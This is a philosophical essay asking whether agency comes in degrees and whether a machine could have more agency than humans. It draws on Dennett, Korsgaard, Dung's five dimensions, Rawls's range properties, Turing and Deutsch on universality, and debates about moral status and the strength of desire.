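The first premise is easiest to defend if an agent is something that acts on beliefs and desires. A newborn turns towards the breast by reflex. Before their first birthday, many babies will push a cushion aside to get at a toy behind it. Some four-year-olds can leave one sweet alone in order to have two later, and a ten-year-old can save up for a bicycle. Children develop these abilities unevenly and a little at a time. Agency seems to have evolved gradually too. Every human being descends from single-celled organisms, and it would be odd if one animal in that line had been the first agent, born to parents that were not agents.

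But human beings also descend from animals that were not mammals, and it would be just as odd if one of our ancestors had been the first mammal, born to a mother that was not one. The class of mammals has a vague boundary, yet the animals clearly inside it, such as horses and mice, are all mammals to the same extent. If agency is like this, the third premise is false, because an all-or-nothing property can have a vague boundary. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, would reject the second premise instead. They think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, so there is a first moment at which the child is an agent.

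The argument is stronger if it relies on a difference between the two cases, which is that the abilities that bring a child to the boundary of agency keep improving afterwards. If getting better at choosing means and sticking to plans makes a child more of an agent between the ages of one and three, it is strange that the same sort of improvement makes no difference between 13 and 23. A defender of the categorical view can reply that the toddler was only getting closer to being an agent, as a learner driver gets closer to having a licence without having part of one. This reply is coherent, but she still has to explain why agency is like a licence.

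Neither version of the argument puts a limit on agency. As far as anyone knows, nothing that has evolved on Earth so far plans better than people do, but this doesn't show that nothing could. If agency increases with these abilities, it could increase past the human level. However, the argument only puts degrees of agency in order and gives no unit for measuring them.

### A ladder of definitions

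Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Davidson's account of agency is too strict because it excludes, among others, small children who may lack the right beliefs and desires. Longin considers the three conditions that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed in 2009 too broad, and thinks that even simple programs meet them (Barandiaran and Almendros deny this). Longin therefore places these definitions at opposite ends of a scale, with other sets of criteria between them.

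One proposal for an intermediate degree of agency draws on research into how children understand other people. Suppose a child watches a woman put a ball in a box and leave the room, and someone then moves the ball to a basket. The child can expect her to look in the box without having the idea of a false belief, just by keeping track of her goal, whether she has come across the ball, and where it was when she last did. Longin suggests that a machine able to do this would be an intermediate kind of agent, and thought in 2020 that few machines could.

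This scale has separate steps, like military ranks, so it puts agents in order but doesn't show how many times more agency one has than another. Longin describes Davidson's notion as the "highest attainable level" of agency, and if that is right, no machine could outrank a human who had reached it. However, it is the highest level only because it is the strictest definition Longin considers. A stricter definition could require that an agent never act against its own better judgement, and most people would fail it. Longin also notes that much of what people do each day is automatic and may not fit Davidson's account.

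John Symons and Syed Abumusab argued in 2024 that philosophers should study agency through its dimensions and degrees rather than look for necessary and sufficient conditions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that the usual conditions are unsuitable, because these conditions treat humans as the model and exclude most animals. But they want a better threshold rather than none. They require, as in van Lier's own account, that an agent's abilities, surroundings and history constrain what it does, and that its actions change these in turn. A cat qualifies because what it does next depends on what it has learned. A single-celled organism does not, because its reaction to light seems to depend on its kind rather than its individual experience. They judged that the language models of the time did not qualify either.

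They keep a threshold because we treat agents differently. We move mugs out of a cat's reach because we know what the cat is likely to do, and we trust people with responsibilities where we merely rely on machines. This shows that a line would be useful, but people often draw useful lines across continuous quantities, such as a voting age of 18. Trust also comes in degrees, since parents trust a child with a door key years before they trust her with a car. Symons and Abumusab's claim about which method is more fruitful does not refute a threshold, though. Both sides could be right if there is a minimum for being an agent and degrees above it.

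### How much we gain by assuming goals

Daniel Dennett approached agency by looking at how we predict what things will do. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, or more easily by assuming that it works as its maker designed it to. The easiest way to predict a chess program is often to assume that it wants to win and work out a good move for it. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. You treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs or purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett thought that if this method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, no further fact is needed for it to have beliefs and desires.

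A thermostat, a dog and a person then differ in how much attributing beliefs and desires to them helps us predict what they will do. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer and believes that it is too cold, but we can predict just as much from the rule that it turns the heating on below 20 °C. If a dog is scratching at a door, assuming that it wants to go out also helps us predict what it will do if we open a different door. The gain is larger with a woman who has promised to meet a six o'clock train. We can predict that she will be on the platform without knowing whether she will walk, drive or take a bus, even though her body would move quite differently in each case.

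Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), uses Dennett's test to decide which artefacts have goals. A table doesn't move, so it has no behaviour for a goal to explain. A pocket calculator calculates, but it doesn't seek or maintain any state, so saying that it "wants" the right answer adds nothing. A chess engine passes, because attributing a goal such as capturing the opponent's queen can help us understand its play.

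The gain seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics without needing to treat us as agents. He answered that they would miss a real pattern, such as what all the different ways of ordering the same shares from a broker have in common. That may show that the pattern is objective, but the gain can still be measured only against another way of predicting. Suppose an engineer replaces the metal strip in a thermostat with a computer of a billion parts that does the same job. Nobody would think the thermostat had become more of an agent, but assuming it has a goal now saves far more effort than before, compared with tracking its parts. Compared with the one-line rule about 20 °C, the assumption still saves none.

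Whether this scale has a top depends on what counts as gain. If gain is the effort saved, there may be no top, because there is no most complicated system. If gain is accuracy, the top is a system whose goals let us predict its behaviour perfectly. Humans are not close to that, since they want incompatible things and forget what they meant to do. A single-minded machine might be easier to predict from its goals than any person. Someone who thinks agency is just this kind of predictability would have to call the machine more of an agent than a person, while others would probably say it is only simpler.

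### Unity of the agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that separate full-fledged action from lesser forms of behavior. These theories give two classes, but Christine Korsgaard offers a scale, on which one movement can be more of an action than another because the person who makes it is more unified.

Korsgaard holds that an action has to come from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in the person. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), she holds that we make ourselves into unified agents by deliberating, and that a good action is one chosen in a way that unifies the person. Her book *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops this into an account of degrees of action. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the idea of acting as a whole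 by comparing a person to a state. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister demands it, the demand is Canada's, because the country's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, if a craving moves someone's hand before she has thought about it, the movement comes from a part of her, but if she considers the craving and decides to go along with it, the movement is hers.

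Korsgaard thinks the principles of practical reason give a person her constitution. These principles include taking the means to one's ends, and Kant's categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on principles we could will as universal laws. Someone who identified with each impulse as it came and had no principle for choosing among them would be a heap of impulses, not an agent.

This seems to make bad action impossible. If behaviour counts as action only when it follows these principles, then a person who violates them has not acted, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame her. Korsgaard replies with an analogy to houses. A house has to give shelter, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a defective one, and it stops being a house only when it fails badly enough. Similarly, an irrational person can be unified enough to act but less unified, and so less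 of an agent, than she could be.

Her most detailed example of disunity is Jeremy, a student whose impulses each defeat the purpose of the one before. He sits down to study for an exam, but feels restless and goes for a walk, which takes him past a shop with an interesting book in the window. He goes in, but before he finds the book he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves without the beer and is in too much pain to study.

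Garnett doubts that Jeremy is disunified in the sense Korsgaard needs. Jeremy has a principle, to act on whichever desire is strongest, and he follows it all evening. A much more principled student could have had the same evening if the book had been a rare present for his father and the friend someone whose affection he hoped to win. Jeremy's lack of a lasting aim doesn't show that he is disunified either, because Korsgaard regards a tyrant who ruthlessly pursues a single aim as even less unified.

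Garnett suspects that "unity" covers two things. One is having a constitution of some kind, which a person may either have or lack. The other is having a good constitution, which comes in degrees but may be no more essential to agency than being clever or agile. If so, Jeremy is worse at being an agent than his classmates, though he is just as much an agent as they are. This seems right about Jeremy, but Korsgaard's scale is more plausible for someone whose impulses undermine each other so thoroughly that she never finishes anything.

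Even if Korsgaard can answer Garnett, Korsgaard's scale has a top, since nothing can be more unified than a completely unified agent. People fall short of the top, so a machine could exceed them, but only by a limited amount. Suppose we could measure unity from 0 to 1, and a typical adult scored 0.6. A perfectly unified machine would then be about 1.67 times as unified as she is (1 ÷ 0.6). For a machine to be a million times as unified, her score could be no higher than one millionth, which seems too low for someone who can keep a job and maintain friendships.

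### Responding to reasons

Research on free will suggests another scale: how responsive someone is to reasons, meaning how good they are at recognising reasons and acting on them. Suppose two women cross a road to reach a café. The first would have waited if a lorry had been coming. The second has a compulsion to cross at exactly nine o'clock and would have stepped out in front of it. They cross for the same reason, but the first is more responsive to reasons.

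Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons for or against it. Kaiserman also accepts that some actions are free and others are not, so freedom can be both a yes-or-no matter and a matter of degree. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, links freedom to a theory of action that explains what someone did by its goal, not its causes.

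One way to build a scale from responsiveness is to ask how many of the reasons that might have applied would have changed what the person did. A being at the top of the scale would respond correctly to every possible reason. People are far below that because they overlook things and give in to temptation, so a machine could be far more responsive than they are.

Another way to measure agency is to ask how far reasons, rather than compulsion or mood, produced the action. The first woman crossed partly because no lorry was coming, since she would have stopped for one. If such reasons fully explain her crossing, she is at the top of the scale, and a far cleverer being crossing the same road could not rank higher.

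These scales give different results when something would have forced a person to act as they did but played no part in the action. A man might buy a raincoat because it is raining, while having a hidden disorder that would have made him buy it even if he had tried to stop himself. Few reasons, if any, would have changed what he did, so he scores badly on the first scale. But the disorder had no effect, and he seems as free as any other customer. That favours the second scale, which leaves less room for machines to exceed people.

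Both scales measure freedom, however, and treating them as scales of agency requires a further premise. A court might partly excuse a woman who acted under a strong compulsion, on the grounds that she was less free than other people, but it would not follow that she was less of an agent than they are. Someone could say that agency just is responsiveness to reasons, but Mele would presumably treat a high degree of responsiveness as a refinement, along with self-control.

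### Dung's five dimensions

Dung thinks no single scale is enough, because scientists and philosophers use the idea of agency for too many purposes. He instead describes each system by its position on five dimensions, each of which comes in degrees.

| Dimension | What gives a system some of it | What gives a system a lot of it | Dung's minimal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks or maintains certain states, so that attributing goals helps to predict it | It works out the value of possible outcomes and acts on the result | All living things; a chess engine |
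| Autonomy | It starts its own activity | It relies more on learning than on what its designer or evolution built in | All animals; a game-playing program trained by reward |
| Efficacy | It changes its surroundings without a human having to act for it | It succeeds in the physical world without human help or monitoring | All animals; robots that pursue goals |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching as steps towards others | It makes coherent plans over long periods | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; programs trained by reward |
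| Intentionality | It can act for reasons, which involves having beliefs | It can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

An experiment on rats shows the difference between a little goal-directedness and a lot. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and then gave them the pellets together with a drug that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no pellets, those that now disliked the pellets pressed less. This suggests that they had connected pressing the lever with a particular outcome and cared about the value of that outcome. A rat pressing purely from habit would have pressed as much as before.

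A cat scores high on autonomy because it acquires new preferences during its life, whereas ChatGPT, as Dung described it, does nothing until someone types a prompt. Following a hard-wired sequence of steps does not count as planning, however long the sequence is. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, lacks efficacy, but she is still an agent and may score high on the other four dimensions. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition, although it might be impossible to score high on all of them without it.

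In Dung's account, goal-directedness is more basic than the rest. A robot that switched itself on and knocked things over at random would be independent of its makers in one sense, but Dung doesn't count it as an agent, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. Having at least minimal goal-directedness is therefore a yes-or-no condition for agency, and agency comes in degrees beyond that.

Dung defends the account mainly by its usefulness. It applies to things of any origin and material, it stays close to how researchers already use the word "agency", and experiments can test for each of its five dimensions. It also gives more information than an account that sorts everything into agents and non-agents, but this doesn't by itself show that agency comes in degrees. A medical record that lists pulse, temperature and blood pressure gives more information about a patient than the word "alive",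 but it doesn't show that some living patients are more alive than others. Dung leaves open whether the usefulness of his account is evidence about the nature of agency or is all we should ask for. A defender of the categorical view could use all five dimensions to describe agents and deny that any of them measures how fully a thing is an agent. The denial is easiest to defend for efficacy, because it seems harsh to say that losing the power to move makes a paralysed woman less of an agent.

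Dung mentions the possibility of beings with full agency, which score the maximum on every dimension. Efficacy seems to have a maximum, which a being reaches when it needs no help. But a system scores higher on planning the further ahead it can plan, and there is no furthest point. A machine that could plan 20 million years ahead would have a million times the range of a person who can plan 20 years ahead. This multiple makes sense because years have a ratio scale, but it applies only to foresight, which is one part of agency on this account.

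### Comparing a bee, a chess engine, a language-model agent and a human

Dung says that it isn't always meaningful to ask which of two systems has more agency. But he says that A has higher agency than B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The example below shows how much this condition settles when comparing a honeybee, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, an adult human, and a language-model agent that can browse the web and run programs. The ranks are illustrative guesses, not measurements, and they are not Dung's. Higher numbers mean more.

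| Illustrative rank | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Language-model agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Adult human | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The bee leaves the hive without anyone asking it to, and it moves pollen with its own legs. The language-model agent may work for a long time without help, but someone else gave it the task, and it acts mostly by changing things inside computers. It ranks above the bee for planning because it can organise work with many different steps. Its rank for intentionality is the most doubtful in the table, because it can state and revise reasons, but those reasons may not be what produces its behaviour. The bee and the engine share the lowest rank for intentionality.

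Agents can be hard to rank even on a single dimension, such as goal-directedness. The chess engine compares the outcomes of possible moves, which is close to what Dung requires for a high level of goal-directedness, but it does so only in chess. The bee pursues several goals in changing conditions but may calculate much less. The bee ranks higher in the table because of its wider range, but someone who gave more weight to calculation could reverse the order.

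With these ranks, the human is above each of the others on every dimension, and the language-model agent is above the chess engine on every dimension, so Dung's condition settles those comparisons. It doesn't settle how the bee compares with the language-model agent, because the bee ranks higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on everything else. It also doesn't settle how the bee compares with the engine, which ranks above the bee only on planning.

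Adding up the ranks doesn't settle these comparisons, because the order can depend on how the dimensions are weighted. With equal weights, the totals are 10 for the bee, 6 for the engine, 12 for the language-model agent and 19 for the human, so the language-model agent is ahead of the bee. But if autonomy and efficacy count three times as much as the other dimensions, the bee gets 22 and the language-model agent gets 20. The table gives no basis for choosing the weights. Someone worried about accidents might give efficacy a large weight, while someone interested in blame might care mostly about intentionality.

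Another defect of adding ranks is that including more agents can reverse the order of two agents that haven't changed. Suppose two simpler insects are added to the table, and both rank between the language-model agent and the bee on autonomy and efficacy and tie with the bee on everything else. The bee's ranks for autonomy and efficacy both rise from 3 to 5. With equal weights, its total rises to 14, overtaking the language-model agent's, which stays at 12.

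Better measurements of each dimension would remove this defect but would not show how to weight the dimensions against each other. We cannot add years of foresight to freedom from supervision any more than we can add metres to kilograms. Physicists combine mass and volume into density because density helps to explain other things, such as which objects float, but nobody has found a law for combining planning with autonomy.

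The philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden have used the theory of voting to study this problem for adjectives that depend on several dimensions. Each dimension is like a voter who ranks the candidates. Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, rank in the order A, B, C on one dimension, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two dimensions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule gives no consistent order. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules also run into difficulty. With at least three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can always produce a complete and consistent order while meeting three modest requirements: it follows unanimous preferences, it compares any two candidates only by how voters rank those two, and it doesn't let one voter decide everything. A theory of agency can get around this by using more information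 than ranks, or by accepting, as Dung does, that some pairs have no overall order.

A machine could have more agency than people even if no one solved this problem. Suppose it matched an adult human on four of the dimensions and made sound plans over a period twice as long. It would have more agency than the human by Dung's condition, and it would score higher on any weighted total that gave planning a positive weight.

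## Thresholds: all-or-nothing properties that rest on abilities that vary

A defender of the threshold view can accept almost all of the graded view's claims about abilities. She can agree that a machine might plan twice as far ahead as any human, and that planning helps to make a thing an agent, but still deny that the machine would be more of an agent, because the human is already past the threshold. Political philosophers have studied such threshold properties for decades to explain how people with unequal abilities could be equals.

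### Points inside a circle

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, considers the objection that equality can't rest on any natural feature of human beings, because there is none that everyone has to the same degree. He answers with what he calls a range property, which everything within a range has equally. His example is being inside a circle. A point (x, y) is inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0) when x² + y² is less than 1. The point (0.9, 0.4) is inside, because 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97, while (0.9, 0.5) is outside, because 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. The centre and (0.9, 0.4) are equally inside the circle, although the centre is much further from the edge.

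Rawls identifies moral personality as the range property in people. It consists of the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, expressed in a plan of life, and the capacity for a sense of justice. Anyone who has both capacities to at least a minimum degree has a right to equal justice. Rawls treats any greater ability as a natural asset. An unusually impartial person may be well suited to being a judge, and may properly enjoy the benefits of the office, but she has no claim to more basic liberty than anyone else.

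Rawls was asking who has a claim to justice, not what makes something an agent. A similar argument about agency would be:

1. A thing is an agent if and only if its abilities to form aims, choose means and carry out plans reach a certain minimum.
2. A thing that is far above the minimum doesn't reach it to a greater degree than a thing that is just above it.
3. So all agents are equally agents, however much their abilities differ.
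4. So a machine with far better abilities than a human would not be more of an agent.

The circle shows that this position is coherent, but it gives no reason to believe the first premise. We could also measure each point's depth, or distance from the edge. The centre has a depth of 1 and (0.9, 0.4) has a depth of about 0.015, so the centre is about 66 times as deep. Being inside the circle and having a certain depth are both legitimate geometric properties, and which one matters depends on what we want to know. Rawls says that a conception of justice settles which range property is the right one. A defender of the threshold view needs a separate reason for thinking that agency is like being inside the circle rather than like depth. Rawls's reason isn't enough, because two people could have equal claims to justice even if one were more of an agent than the other.

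### Universal computers

Computer science has a proven threshold. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple kind of machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, could do the work of all the others. If you write another machine's table and input on its tape, it can look up the right rule at each step and do what the other machine would have done. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so each can compute whatever the other can.

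One machine can therefore be a million times faster than another without being more universal. A calculation that takes the fast machine one second would take the slow one about eleven and a half days, ignoring the extra steps that imitation takes, but both would get the same answer. Nobody has to stipulate that variation above this threshold doesn't count, because once a machine can imitate all the others, giving it more rules or symbols adds nothing to what it can compute. The threshold is also surprisingly low, since some universal machines have very few rules.

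The proof assumes that the machine never runs out of tape. Every real computer has limited memory, so it is universal only in the sense that it would be universal with enough memory.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, applies the idea of universality to people in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A review, Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes the book's theme as the universality and unlimited problem-solving ability of reason. Deutsch is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. From the passages quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, his argument is roughly this:

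1. Human brains can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits with tools, from pencil and paper to computers.
3. If something were beyond human understanding for any other reason, it would have no explanation at all.
4. Everything in the world has an explanation.
5. So people can understand anything that any being can understand.

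Deutsch calls a being that can do this a universal explainer. He guesses that every true AI would be a universal explainer too, and therefore also a person. He allows that other levels of universality could exist, but he knows of no good argument for them. He thinks a program can get steadily better at imitating a person without coming any closer to thinking.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that people seem to differ too much for this to be true. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored too low to do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that in principle they could, unless they had brain damage. He thinks most of them have adequate hardware but lack the right knowledge and interests, which he compares to software.

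Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. He suggested that the cat has a limited form of creativity, in which case human creativity might be limited too, at a higher level. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, and that telling a story around a campfire takes something that cats lack altogether. Deutsch needs some reply like this because if a cat has a little of what people have, people might have only part of what some other being has.

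The third step of Deutsch's argument is the hardest to accept. Something could be beyond human understanding and still have an explanation that other beings grasp. In the interview, Deutsch answers that people could add to their brains any hardware those beings relied on. But this shows that people could become like those beings, not that they already match them.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. One commenter in the online discussion says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. Another points out that Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining. That seems right, but it means Turing's proof covers only computing. Nobody has yet defined explaining precisely enough to prove a similar theorem about it.

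### Looking for a universal agent

To prove that agency has a similar threshold, someone would need to define a class of agents and say what counts as one agent doing what another does. They would then need to show that every agent above the threshold could do whatever any other agent could, given enough time and resources.

A person can follow almost any plan that someone else writes out in small enough steps, so perhaps she can slowly do whatever any other agent can do. Turing's result about computation doesn't depend on speed, because the answer to a sum is the same whenever you finish it. But speed seems to be part of the ability to act, because many actions have to happen on time. A driver, for example, has to work out when to brake before the car crashes.

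Following a plan is also different from making one. A soldier can carry out a general's campaign one order at a time without having planned any of it or knowing what it is for. So even if people could carry out the plans of a much better planner, this wouldn't show that they were its equals in agency.

Reflection may be a more promising candidate for universality. Someone who can ask whether she has a good reason for wanting something can ask the same about that reason, and then about the standards she used to judge it. In principle, she can question any of her attitudes. A faster being with a better memory could ask more of these questions, but perhaps none of a new kind. This is only an argument from analogy, though. People lose track after a few rounds and are often wrong about their own motives, so in practice a person may never question some of her attitudes.

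### Why should variation above the line stop counting?

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares views like Rawls's to a moral theory on which taller is better and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. This is coherent, but if height matters so much, why doesn't someone who is seven feet tall have a higher status than someone who is barely over six? Arneson thinks that Rawls has no answer to the same question about the sense of justice. People vary in how well they judge what is fair and in how firmly they act on it, and Rawls just stipulates that these differences don't matter above the minimum. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, notes that the problem also arises if we base equality on the capacity to care for others, because some people have more of that too.

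Arneson considers whether some other capacity might have no degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that having second-order volitions makes something a person. To have one is to want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Arneson imagines deer that, when in heat, feel a passing revulsion against their ordinary desire to graze and will it to stop. These deer have a second-order volition, but it would be odd to call them persons if otherwise similar deer were not.

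Arneson also considers Kant's idea that persons can set ends for themselves. A being might set an end three times in its life, once a decade, and the end might always be to have lunch now. If the bare capacity to set ends has no degrees, this being has it as fully as anyone. Arneson says that what we actually value is the capacity to choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace while weighing complex considerations, and some people are clearly better at that than others.

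An all-or-nothing capacity may therefore be too trivial to matter, and the capacities that do matter may come in degrees. This is a serious problem for equal moral status but a smaller one for the threshold view of agency. Someone could say that the lunch-setter is as much an agent as anyone else, and a defender of the categorical view could say the same of a bacterium, because calling something an agent need not be praise.

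Ian Carter replied in defense of equality in 2011. He argued that respecting people as agents involves treating them as opaque. Once we know that someone has the minimum abilities, we should not examine how far her abilities exceed it. For example, a government that gave extra votes to people who reason well would have to assess each citizen's reasoning, which could be demeaning even if the results were accurate. Carter thus gives a reason for stopping at the minimum instead of just stipulating it. But his argument concerns how we should treat people. It doesn't show that they are all agents to the same degree, and the advice not to grade their abilities would have little point if those abilities didn't differ.

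Jeremy Waldron defended range properties in his 2017 book *One Another's Equals*. He thinks anyone who relies on one has to explain why it matters, and can do so while still paying attention to the variation within the range. Legal jurisdiction is an example. A town one mile inside the Scottish border is as much subject to Scots law as a town in the middle of Scotland, even though the distance to the border may matter to a lorry driver. Perhaps agency is a range property when we want to know who can make a promise. A machine much more able than people could then be bound by its promises to the same degree as they are. But other purposes may call for a finer measure. For example, we blame a ten-year-old less than an adult for the same theft, although both can act.

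Christiano (2014), who defends equality on the basis of rationality, ends with two options. He could accept that differences in rational capacity bring some differences in moral status, or treat rational capacity above the threshold like natural talent, so that differences in it call for some redistribution but don't affect status. He finds neither fully satisfactory, but leans towards the second.

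Even if variation above the line doesn't count, we still have to say where the line is. Many philosophers answer that it is vague, like the line between short and tall people. A 2025 article, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, objects that a vague zone also has edges, and that we can ask why they are where they are. The article contrasts moral status with freezing. Water can be more or less cold, but physics explains why it freezes at 0 °C. A pass mark is where it is because the examiners chose it. The threshold for moral status seems to have neither kind of explanation.

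We can explain what changes at the threshold for universality in computing, as we can for freezing. Agency might have such a threshold too, if certain abilities combined at some point to produce something new. The article calls theories like this "click views". According to it, they are more plausible for something basic, such as consciousness, than for rational agency, and no worked-out version seems to exist.

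### Layers of agency

If greater abilities can take a thing past one threshold, there may be another threshold above the human level. Even Turing's threshold has others above it. In 1939, he described machines with an "oracle" that answers questions no ordinary machine can, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Mathematicians have since studied an endless hierarchy of these machines. Nobody knows how to build one, but the idea shows that proving a machine universal within one class doesn't rule out a more powerful class.

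Several theories already describe more than one threshold at or below the human level. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes minimal, intentional, reflective and rational agency. Sebo's later distinction is similar but has no separate layer for reflection. The 2024 paper suggests that each of the three layers above minimal agency might give a being moral significance even if it were not conscious.

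| Layer | What it requires | What it may add morally |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | Setting and pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions | Life can go better or worse for the agent as its desires succeed or fail |
| Reflective agency | Forming attitudes about one's own attitudes, and accepting or rejecting them | Desires become the agent's own in a new sense, and it can care how others relate to it |
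| Rational agency | Asking whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and adopting principles | The agent can make social contracts, have responsibilities and, on some views, command a special respect |

A woman who wants a cigarette and goes out to buy one is exercising intentional agency. If she wishes she didn't want it, she is also a reflective agent. If she asks whether that wish is justified and adopts a rule about when to smoke, she is a rational agent as well.

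These layers differ in kind, but Long and colleagues allow for degrees within them. Most adult humans can think in propositions, which are thoughts that can be true or false and have logical relations to one another. This gives people powerful forms of all three layers, while many animals may have more limited ones. A machine could therefore belong to the same layer as people and still be better at what that layer involves.

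The list ends with rational agency, but the definitions don't rule out a further layer. One candidate is direct control over one's own desires. A smoker who decides she would be better off without the desire for cigarettes usually still has it. A machine that could edit its own desires might delete a desire as soon as it rejected it. But people can also change their desires, slowly, through treatment or new habits, so the machine might only be better at something people already do. Any candidate that people can describe will probably have this problem. Rational agency may be the highest layer, or people may be able to imagine only improved versions of the agency they have.

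### Moral status above that of persons

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether technology could give enhanced humans a higher moral status than persons have. Moral status concerns how much a being matters for its own sake and how strongly morality protects it. A being's stronger desires might give it greater claims on others without giving it a higher status. The dispute is relevant to agency because many philosophers think rational agency gives persons a higher status than other animals.

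Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that we have no good reason to expect a moral status higher than that of persons. He thinks persons have their status because they can hold one another accountable by giving reasons and responding to them. Anyone who can do this well enough has full status, and doing it better doesn't raise that status. A higher status would require some other capacity that mattered in a new way, and Buchanan doubted that anyone had identified one. His argument assumes that moral status depends on reaching a threshold of agency, and that if there were another threshold above it, we would probably have some idea what it was.

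Jeff McMahan, also writing in 2009, started by comparing people with animals. If people have a higher status than dogs because their psychological capacities are so much greater, then beings whose capacities exceeded ours by a similar amount might have a higher status than we do. Anyone who denies this has to explain why such a gap gives us a higher status than dogs but wouldn't give those beings a higher status than us. The argument assumes that the important capacities can increase beyond the human level, or that there is another threshold above it. Buchanan could reply that dogs don't give reasons at all, so they aren't just worse at it than people.

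In 2013, Thomas Douglas argued that Buchanan had not ruled out a higher status. As mental capacities increase, status might keep rising steadily, rise more and more slowly, or stop rising once a being is a person. Only the last possibility excludes a higher status.

Even if status kept rising with ability, a far more able being might have only slightly higher status. Suppose, for illustration, that a being with capacity c has status c ÷ (c + 1). A human with a capacity of 9 then has a status of 0.9. A being with a million times that capacity has a status of almost 1, which is only about 11 per cent higher. Douglas assumes that the agency behind status can increase past the human level, but does not assume that status would increase in proportion.

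Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. He saw no good reason for the series to stop with us. A mouse can't understand what persons have that it lacks, so our inability to describe the next step is weak evidence that there isn't one. This argument assumes that a higher kind of agency might be as far beyond our understanding as ours is beyond a mouse's. Deutsch would reject that assumption, because he thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. Even if Agar is right about the limits of our imagination, a short series and a capacity that nobody can describe are little evidence that a further step exists.

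People who believe that humans rank far above animals, but that no machine could rank above humans, face a further difficulty. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that because the line's location is arbitrary, crossing it can make only a moderate difference to status. Any large difference must come mainly from how far beings are from the line. Suppose the line is at 5 on some scale of ability, with a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. If distance above the line counts, the adult can rank far above the dolphin, but also ranks above the child. If it doesn't, the adult and the child are equals, but both rank only a little above the dolphin.

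The article is about people and animals, but the same reasoning applies to a machine at 1,000. If distance above the line counts, the machine ranks above the adult. If it doesn't, the two are equal, but the adult loses her large lead over the dolphin. Anyone who wants to keep both that lead and the adult's equality with the machine would have to show that crossing the line makes a large difference by itself, and explain why the line is at 5.

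## Whether one being can desire more than another

Desire seems more likely than agency to be something one being can have more of than another. It sounds odd to say that a girl is twice the agent her brother is, but natural to say that she wants the last slice of cake more than he does. If the strength of desire varies between beings, a machine could perhaps want something a million times more strongly than any person can. On the belief-desire model, desires are part of what makes a thing an agent, so the machine would exceed people in at least one part of agency.

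"Wanting more" can mean several things. A being may have a desire that another lacks, or may have more desires. One of its desires may be stronger than its others, or stronger than another being's desire for the same thing. Its desires may also feel more intense, although many desires hardly feel like anything. A man who crosses the road to buy groceries wants to cross it, but Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, doubts that this desire feels like anything.

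Having a desire does not itself come in amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats desires as dispositions to act, as the belief-desire model does. Other theories require a being to have enough of a group of features, such as taking pleasure in the thing, thinking it good and paying attention to reasons for having it. "Enough" is vague, but, as with mammals, a vague boundary need not create degrees among the clear cases. If a girl and a machine both clearly want to win a game of chess, one can want it more than the other only by having a stronger desire.

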